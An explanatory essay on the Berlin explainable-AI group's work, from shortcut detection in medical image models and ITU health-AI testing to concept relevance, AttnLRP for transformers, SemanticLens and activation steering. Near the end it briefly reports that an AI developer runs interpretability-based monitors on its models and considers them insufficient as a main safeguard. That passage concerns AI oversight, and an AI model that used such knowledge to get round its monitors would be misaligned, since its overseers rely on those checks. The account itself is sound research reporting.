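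These collections already contain shortcuts. In the skin photographs, colourful plasters appear mostly beside harmless moles, and rulers mostly beside malignant ones. Because nobody knows the full extent of these natural shortcuts, the researchers also planted some. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some of the melanoma pictures, printed timestamps on images of diseased digestive tracts, and brightened X-rays of enlarged hearts.

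SpRAy found the black circle from ordinary heatmaps because the circle is always in the same place, but it missed the rulers, which can lie anywhere. Images with rulers formed a group only when the researchers clustered the relevance of neurons in a late layer instead of the relevance of pixels. A person has to confirm that such a group reflects a fault. The researchers then compute a direction in the layer's activations that separates images with the artefact from images without it. The further an image lies along this direction, the more likely it is to contain the artefact, so the direction also helps to find examples that human labellers overlooked.

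There are several ways to use the direction for a correction. One is to train the model a little further with a penalty for responding to it. Another needs no training and removes the direction from the activations, either for every image or only for images that seem to contain the artefact. *Ensuring medical AI safety* gives the following accuracies for one type of network, first on clean test images and then on test images that all contain the planted artefact, whatever their class:

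| Version of the model | Skin | Digestive tract | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.44 |
| Further training with a penalty | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| Direction removed for every image | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Direction removed only where needed | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

The uncorrected skin model seems to perform reasonably well until the black circle appears in every image, and then it is wrong on most of them. The penalty corrects most of these errors with almost no downside. Removing the direction for every image also removes some legitimate information, which explains the drop from 0.97 to 0.83 on clean images of the digestive tract.

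These are good results, but the researchers knew the artefacts were there, and finding them without knowing what to expect is harder. Pahde and colleagues note that a very dominant shortcut may not stand out as unusual, since most of the images share it, and that every step still needs an expert's judgement. The heatmaps also improved less than the models' behaviour did. In the corrected skin model, LRP still assigned 42% of the relevance to the black circle, compared with 55% before.

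### Are performance figures enough?

In *Artificial intelligence*, an article for the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, Samek questions whether tests alone can justify trust in AI. For years, he writes, developers judged models only by performance figures, and explanation methods then showed that some high-scoring models were cheating. He is answering the common view that people don't need to understand AI to trust it, just as they take medicines whose exact mechanism nobody fully understands because the medicines have passed good tests.

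The comparison with medicines is stronger than this suggests. In a good drug trial, researchers assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random, so hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to produce the result. Regulators also keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. The horse classifier had no comparable check, because its test pictures carried the same tags as its training pictures. A defender of the comparison can argue that AI needs better tests, with or without explanations. The COVID-19 study supports this argument, since measuring accuracy separately for each source exposed the fault before anyone computed a heatmap.

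But the researchers could split the results only because they knew the source of each image. Kauffmann and colleagues stress that BiLRP did not need this information. Nobody would have thought to test a horse classifier on a Ferrari with a tag in the corner unless a heatmap had pointed to the tag. Careful test design can also miss a shortcut. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* describes programs that were supposed to identify the mutations that drive cancer but had learned to recognise the genes in which such mutations often occur. The usual way of separating training data from test data did not prevent this.

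Samek is right that a high score on test data from the same source as the training data can't justify trust. But his examples don't show that explanations are always necessary, and certainly not that they are enough. In the strongest cases, researchers got the idea of what to test from a heatmap, then found the proof by testing the model on altered images. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, lists such tests as a separate method, in which researchers change one factor, hold everything else constant and see whether the answer changes. Heatmaps that look fine are weaker evidence than a failed test, as the unnoticed aeroplane padding shows.

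### Machine learning for 5G, and a standard for compression

HHI took part in work on what a proper test of an AI model should include beyond a single accuracy figure. This work took place at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards. The ITU does its early work in temporary focus groups, which are open to everyone and prepare material that its permanent study groups can turn into standards.

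Samek's documented role was in a focus group on a different subject, machine learning for 5G mobile networks. Fraunhofer HHI's *New ITU Focus Group "Machine Learning for Future Networks including 5G"* (2018) names Slawomir Stanczak, head of HHI's wireless department, as chairman of the group and Samek as chair of its working group on data formats and machine learning technologies. According to ITU's *Machine Learning for 5G* (2018), that working group was to classify the learning algorithms used in communication networks and define the data formats they need, with safeguards for security and privacy. Samek and others wrote an overview of these methods and their requirements for the focus group. *AI Standardisation worldwide and in Europe*, a presentation by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, later cited the overview in a proposal for testing AI in networks.

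According to ITU's *Focus Group on Machine Learning for Future Networks including 5G*, the group worked from January 2018 to July 2020 and drafted ten technical specifications. Slides hosted by Isocore show that in 2019 the responsible study group accepted the first three deliverables as three Recommendations (ITU's term for standards) and one supplement.

Samek also belongs to the expert group for a standard that grew out of HHI's work on video. The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), best known for video formats, wanted a common compressed format for trained neural networks so that a device could receive and run a network from any developer. The standard appeared in 2022 as ISO/IEC 15938-17. Its core technique rounds a network's weights to a limited set of values and gives frequent values short codes. HHI's version, DeepCABAC, adapted this coding step from video compression. The standard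 specifies how to store and send a network and does not address whether the network's answers are right.

### The focus group on AI for health

The ITU ran the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health with the World Health Organization (WHO) from July 2018, mainly to test AI. Wiegand, HHI's executive director, chaired it. The officers listed in ITU's *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2019) also include Markus Wenzel of HHI, who chaired the working group on operations. Samek isn't on the list, but he contributed through joint publications.

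According to the 2019 briefing, medicines regulators knew how to certify tools that help doctors with an analysis, but not tools that perform the analysis themselves, so AI for health remained mostly an academic exercise. The focus group originally planned to offer a benchmark that regulators could trust. Developers would submit trained models, and the group would run them on test data that it kept secret. Regulators could then base a certificate on figures such as sensitivity, the share of sick people whom the model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears.

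Keeping test data secret stops developers from training on it, but a model can still use a shortcut that appears in both the secret data and the training data. A hidden test set like the one in the COVID-19 study would have given the classifier a specificity of about 86%, and that figure would not have shown that the classifier was using the writing on the X-rays. The plan therefore depended on performance figures in the way Samek criticises, unless the group collected its data from many independent places.

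The group's later work went beyond benchmarking. ITU lists working groups on ethics, regulation, data handling, assessment methods, clinical evaluation and operations, and ITU (2022) mentions another for collaboration and outreach. Topic groups, of which there were 11 in 2019 and eventually 24, worked on particular medical uses, from tuberculosis to identifying snakes after a bite.

The group also developed an audit procedure that checks models for bias, robustness and interpretability as well as accuracy. In *ML4H Auditing: From Paper to Practice* (2020), a team led by Luis Oala, then a researcher at HHI, tried it on models for diabetic eye disease, Alzheimer's disease and leukaemia. They concluded that an audit has to fit the individual case, which makes a single universal benchmark less plausible. Samek and Wiegand were among the many co-authors of a 2021 editorial, also led by Oala, that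 called for routine auditing and quality control of medical AI but didn't report a test.

According to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*, the group closed on 30 September 2023 after producing 36 deliverables on ethics, regulation, technology and clinical evaluation. It had been given two years, and ITU's *FG-AI4H progress report (July 2020 to January 2022)* (2022) includes a request for more time. The main gap is the benchmark. Volunteers in an Open Code Initiative were building software for an assessment platform, but the ITU refers to the platform's "building blocks", and the work passed to the successor organisation. The ITU's summary of the results mentions no product that a regulator certified on the basis of the group's tests. The group left useful guidance for people who evaluate medical AI, but this is less than the certification route it had set out to create.

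The ITU, the WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched the focus group's successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, in July 2023. According to WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health*, the focus group had recognised the need for a permanent institution. The new body's mission is to enable, facilitate and implement AI in healthcare, so it both promotes the technology and works on how to assess it.

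### German white papers on auditing and explanation

In Germany, HHI worked on auditing with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the association of the TÜV companies, which inspect cars, lifts and industrial plants. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2021), their first white paper, concluded that standards and tools for auditing AI were either still in development or not ready for practical use. It recommended starting with a few safety-critical applications and generalising from them later. A second white paper with the same main title followed in 2022, and Samek and Wiegand co-authored both. The second paper introduced a "certification readiness matrix", a grid with the stages of an AI system's life on one axis and properties such as security and robustness on the other. For each combination, experts rate how well existing methods can examine the system. Empty or low-scoring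 cells show where methods still need to be developed.

Plattform Lernende Systeme, to which Samek belongs, published a white paper in 2025 on explanations for different audiences. The audience matters in auditing because a developer looking for a shortcut that a model has learned can use thousands of clustered heatmaps, while a patient wants to know why a program flagged one mole, and an inspector needs a pass-or-fail criterion.

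HHI researchers have begun to work out such criteria for medicine. *Artificial intelligence under scrutiny* (Ma, Weicken et al., 2025) derives quality criteria and testing tools from the requirements for medical AI, with explainability as its detailed example. Its authors include Pahde, Lapuschkin and Samek, who look for shortcuts in models, and Wiegand, the former chair of the health focus group.

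## From heatmaps to concepts, language models and single neurons, 2022 to 2026

A heatmap shows where a network found the features that raised or lowered its score, but not what those features were. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether the stripe's colour or shape mattered, or how much the head counted compared with the spotted feathers. Heatmaps for other birds nearly always highlight the head or upper body too, so they reveal little about how the network tells species apart.

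In a 2025 press release that quotes Samek at length, Fraunhofer HHI divides the history of explainable AI into three periods. By its account, researchers explained single predictions from 2012 to 2018, studied the inner workings of models from 2018 to 2023, and have since aimed to understand whole models systematically. This division fits the Berlin groups' work better than the field as a whole. Researchers elsewhere were collecting the images that most strongly activate single neurons well before 2018, a practice that Achtibat and colleagues describe as a decade old.

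### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, produces a separate heatmap for each concept, a pattern that people can recognise, such as fur or a wheel. It runs LRP backwards from the output, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of all neurons to zero except those that respond to the concept. It then passes the remaining relevance down to the pixels.

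In the small network that illustrated LRP's basic rule, the hidden neurons h1 and h2 had relevances of 6 and −1. If CRP keeps only h1, the input x1 receives 4 and x2 receives 2. If it keeps only h2, they receive −2 and 1. Adding the two results gives the ordinary LRP scores, 2 for x1 and 3 for x2. An ordinary heatmap is therefore a sum of concept heatmaps, and opposing contributions can offset each other in that sum.

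In image networks, CRP usually selects a channel, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions. To find out what a channel responds to, researchers traditionally collected the images that activated it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction, because a channel can respond strongly to something that has no effect on the prediction or counts against it. For example, four channels in one network all responded to buttons and keys. For a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons received positive relevance, while one for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

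For the Northern Flicker, CRP identified channels for dots, a red spot, black eyes and stripes. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction. The channel for red spots also responded to a red stripe in the tail feathers, which suggests that the colour mattered, not only the markings on the head. The researchers named these concepts themselves after looking at the example images, and described their reading as subjective.

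They also tested whether such explanations help non-experts. They trained two image classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the picture, and recruited 25 people for each of five explanation methods. Participants had to judge from the explanations whether the border had influenced a prediction. With CRP, they recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it was present and ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. The next best method, Grad-CAM, which highlights coarse regions of an image, reached 74.9% and 52.6%. Integrated gradients reached 53.7% and 49.7%, hardly better than guessing, but its users were the most confident in their answers.

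The study is good evidence that example images help people interpret a heatmap. But participants knew which fault to look for, which made the task much easier than searching for an unknown one. Even so, CRP users wrongly reported the fault in more than a quarter of the cases without it. They also rated CRP's explanations as the least clear.

### Why attention needs its own rules

Transformers, the network design behind current language models, use attention to combine information across words. For each word, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a word's query with the keys of the other words to get a score for each. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the model uses these shares as weights in a sum of the values:

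A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, A contains the attention weights and O is the output. LRP's basic rule was designed for sums with fixed weights. In attention, the weights also depend on the input, so they should receive some of the credit.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022), which Müller and Montavon co-wrote, proposed an earlier solution. Its method, which later papers call CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. This makes the calculation stable, but it explains what information the model took from a word and not why the model selected that word. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues used deep Taylor decomposition to derive rules for the parts that CP-LRP leaves out.

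AttnLRP's simplest rule is for matrix products. Each term in AV multiplies an attention weight by a value, and AttnLRP assigns half of the term's relevance to each. If a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 produce 2, and the relevance is also 2, the weight and the value each receive 1. CP-LRP would assign the whole 2 to the value. AttnLRP also splits relevance equally between queries and keys.

Softmax is harder because it produces equal shares even when all the scores are zero, so part of its output does not come from the scores at all. AttnLRP assigns that part to a bias term and lets the relevance stop there:

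R_i = x_i · (R′_i − s_i · Σ_j R′_j)

Here x_i is a score, s_i the share that softmax computes from it, and R′ the relevance arriving from the layer above. With two words whose scores are 1 and 0, the shares are about 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first share and none at the second, the first score receives 0.27, the second receives nothing, and the bias absorbs the remaining 0.73. Earlier attempts to return all the relevance to the scores could be numerically unstable.

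Normalisation layers rescale a list of numbers to a standard size. Approximating them in the same way would let the bias absorb almost all the relevance, so AttnLRP passes relevance through the rescaling step unchanged. CP-LRP already did this as a practical fix, and Achtibat and colleagues derived the rule.

### Cost and accuracy

AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass. A version that saves memory takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Methods that remove one word at a time need a forward pass for every word, which takes a lot of computation for long texts.

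To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced words in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means the method better separates important words from unimportant ones. The researchers also used questions whose answers were marked in the text and counted how often the most relevant word was in the marked answer.

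| Method | Film reviews, Llama 2 (area) | Wikipedia, Llama 2 (area) | Questions, Mixtral (share correct) | Questions, Flan-T5 (share correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

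AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP is largest on Mixtral, which sends each word through a selection of smaller networks called experts. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to the additional softmax functions and products in those layers. On Flan-T5, which has neither, the lead is small. In an image transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and CP-LRP 2.53, but CP-LRP reached 6.06 when it used the gamma rule too, so most of that improvement has little to do with attention.

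The questions provide weaker evidence because a model may also rely on words outside the marked answer. AttnLRP was also not the best method on every measure. On Mixtral, AtMan, which suppresses the attention paid to individual words, matched the full extent of the answer better.

AttnLRP also gives relevance scores to neurons inside the model. In the small language model Phi-1.5, these scores led the researchers to a neuron that responded to texts about cold and contributed strongly to the model's answer that ice bears live in the "Arctic". When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sugar, the model placed the bears in a candy store. Amplifying a neuron for dryness placed them in the desert. As with the horse classifier, the changed output is better evidence of what the neurons do than the relevance scores are.

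### The disagreement with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out is a simple way to measure a word's importance by removing it and seeing how much the score changes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares it with both versions of LRP in BERT, an older language model. On short film reviews from the SST collection, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with leave-one-out, against 0.52 for CP-LRP (1 would be perfect agreement). On the longer reviews in the IMDB collection, the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. The researchers conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, especially in the middle and later layers.

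However, a low correlation with leave-one-out doesn't show that AttnLRP is wrong, because leave-one-out is itself a questionable standard. If a model multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, removing any factor reduces the result to zero, so each factor gets credit for all 24. The deletion tests that You and colleagues ran also favour LRP. On the IMDB reviews, leave-one-out scored 3.14 for separating important from unimportant words, while AttnLRP scored 6.36 and CP-LRP scored 6.75.

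The other objection from You and colleagues is harder to dismiss. Under AttnLRP's halving rule, relevance scores depend on the order of multiplication. If the model calculates (2 × 3) × 4, the scores for 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 6 and 12. If it calculates 2 × (3 × 4), they are 12, 6 and 6. They also built two simple attention networks without softmax that computed the same function but multiplied in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. A user who wants to know why a model gave an answer has no reason to care about the order, although a defender could say that it is part of the calculation. Softmax prevents the same direct test in ordinary transformers, so the size of the problem there remains unclear.

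You and colleagues suggest applying LRP to larger blocks of attention, but have not developed the method. It might work because, in the multiplication example, AttnLRP's rule gives 8 to each of the three factors when applied to them together, whatever their order. Other researchers have proposed fixes for different weaknesses. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier rules ignore positional encoding, the information about each word's place in the text, and so violate conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations instead of whole layers, so that LRP can run on any network design. That makes the method easier to apply, but wouldn't by itself remove the dependence on order.

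### Pruning and function vectors

The group has used relevance scores to change language models as well as to explain them. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (2025), Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues run a model on reference texts, average each weight's relevance, and set the least relevant weights to zero.

The result depends on which texts the researchers use. They use general texts to find weights that the model rarely needs, and remove these to make it smaller. Texts for a single task let them find its circuit, the part of the network that performs the task. One such task is working out who receives something, as in "Anna and Ben were in the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", where the answer is Anna. To correct a fault such as toxic output, the researchers compare the scores from toxic and general texts and remove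 weights that are relevant mainly to the toxic ones.

They report that pruning substantially reduced the size of Llama and OPT models with little loss of performance, and that the method was especially effective at extracting circuits. The practical gain from compression is smaller than one would expect from the number of removed weights, because current chips are poorly suited to models with scattered zeros. Others have taken up the approach to circuits. *RelP* (2025) uses relevance to search for them, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes AttnLRP in its comparison of methods.

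*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that reason step by step, pruning by importance for the final answer destroyed reasoning accuracy but barely changed perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text. Checking only perplexity would therefore have missed the damage. The study also could not separate importance for reasoning from general importance, or locate importance in groups of fewer than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled out. This matters for the group's correction technique, which depends on separating the weights behind a fault from those the model needs for everything else.

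The numbers are clearer for function vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that make a model perform a task, such as finding an antonym, without an instruction in the prompt. Researchers build them from the average outputs of a few attention heads, parallel units that each compute attention separately. To choose the heads, researchers usually insert each one's average output while the model processes an uninformative prompt and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes, which takes a separate run for every head.

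Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, chose heads with AttnLRP instead. They traced relevance from the answer back to the words that define the task, such as "country" in an instruction to name the country of a capital city, and selected the 20 heads that gave these words the most relevance. On three models with three to eight billion parameters, this method was about 500 times faster than the usual one and raised accuracy by up to 0.194 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Putting each head's output back in its original place, rather than adding the outputs together at one point, raised accuracy by up to 0.156.

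The speed is a clear advantage. The gain in accuracy holds when one set of heads has to serve all tasks, but the usual method did about as well when the researchers chose separate heads for each task. The two methods also selected mostly different heads, so the model may be able to use a head for the task even if it isn't on the list. The researchers still had to pick the task-defining words by hand.

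### SemanticLens and the skin cancer model

With CRP, a person still has to look at example images and name the concepts, which is impractical for thousands of neurons. SemanticLens automates this step. The group released it as a preprint in January 2025 and later published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025). The method collects the images that activate a neuron most, uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part, and feeds the crops to a foundation model such as CLIP, which places pictures and text in a common space. The average position of about 30 crops gives the neuron's position in that space.

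A user can then search for neurons as in a search engine. The foundation model converts a word such as "watermark" into a position, and SemanticLens finds the neurons whose positions lie in the most similar direction. It subtracts each neuron's similarity to an empty text to reduce the influence of the background. The same comparison can label neurons from a list, or leave them unlabelled if no label fits.

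Dreyer and colleagues found more than a hundred dog-related neurons in a widely used image network, but none for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. For the class "ox", the network relied partly on palm trees, carts and Indian people, because many of the training pictures showed oxen at work in fields. The researchers tested this with generated pictures that contained these features but no ox. A single feature had little effect, but when all three appeared together, "ox" was among the network's five most likely answers for more than half of the pictures. The network also used background or misleading features in all 26 other classes they examined.

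The medical example is a network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. Dermatologists use the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. Dreyer and colleagues translated the rule into visible concepts, such as a ragged border or a blue-white veil, and used a CLIP model trained on pictures of skin to search the network for matching neurons. A single photograph can't show a mole evolving, or changing over time, so they substituted a crusty surface.

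The network had learned several of the medical concepts, but it also had neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. Plasters and reddened skin counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma. The group already knew these Clever Hans features from other skin models, but here a text search located the neurons responsible.

Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output slightly improved accuracy on clean pictures, as did retraining on altered images. But the pruned network remained highly sensitive to the misleading features. When the researchers gave the pictures a reddish tint, its accuracy on non-melanoma cases still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced this sensitivity, so the labels had helped identify a real problem but not all of its sources.

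### Can a neural network be documented like an aircraft?

Samek presents SemanticLens as a step towards inspecting AI as engineers inspect an Airbus, whose parts all have a known function and reliability. Fraunhofer HHI goes further and says that the system closes the gap between AI and such machines. This is an overstatement, because engineers design each part for a purpose, whereas training gives neurons no such purpose and many of them do several jobs. The CRP researchers found a channel that detected watermarks, but the network also used it to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Removing the channel as faulty could therefore damage legitimate answers.

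Dreyer and colleagues try to measure the problem by dividing a neuron's example images into two groups and calculating how much the groups differ in meaning. Their measures of interpretability agreed well with human judgements (correlations above 0.74) in studies with more than 218 participants. By these measures, neurons in image transformers were harder to interpret than those in the older ResNet design. Training a network to keep more of its neurons inactive made them easier to interpret, so developers can influence how well such an inspection will work.

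Labels are another source of error because they come from a second neural network, CLIP, which has Clever Hans faults of its own. It rated pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo, and a mistake like that could give a neuron the wrong name. Some neurons match no label but can still matter. The neurons for palm trees and Indian people were initially among them. SemanticLens is a useful index of a model's parts, but it can't yet certify what each part does, because neurons lack the independent specifications that an aircraft inspector can check against.

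Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has moved away from the similarly ambitious goal of explaining networks completely, which had proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that its interpretability team would instead concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

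SemanticLens also describes internal activity in words, so the two approaches differ mainly in how complete the descriptions must be. A monitor can be useful if it catches some problems that other checks miss, but an inspection of every component is only as good as its coverage. The skin cancer model shows how much an incomplete inspection can leave behind. For now, the evidence supports using SemanticLens more modestly, as a search tool for faults.

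### From explaining models to steering them

In 2025 Samek predicted that explainable AI would move over the coming years from after-the-fact explanations to interactive methods, and that explanation would be central to how people work with AI. He left open which explanations help which users, and how people could give a model corrections without misunderstandings. The press release described explanation in this forecast as an "active control mechanism".

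His group's work has since moved in this direction. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), including Lapuschkin and Samek, ask whether steering, or changing a model's internal activity while it runs, could become the next way to adapt language models. Function vectors are one form of steering, and Pham and colleagues tried using them to make a small Llama model translate a sentence about loving Yellowstone National Park into Spanish. The standard vector had no visible effect, and the model carried on in English. With their own method, the model replied "Me too!" and switched to Spanish, but it asked questions about the park instead of translating the sentence.
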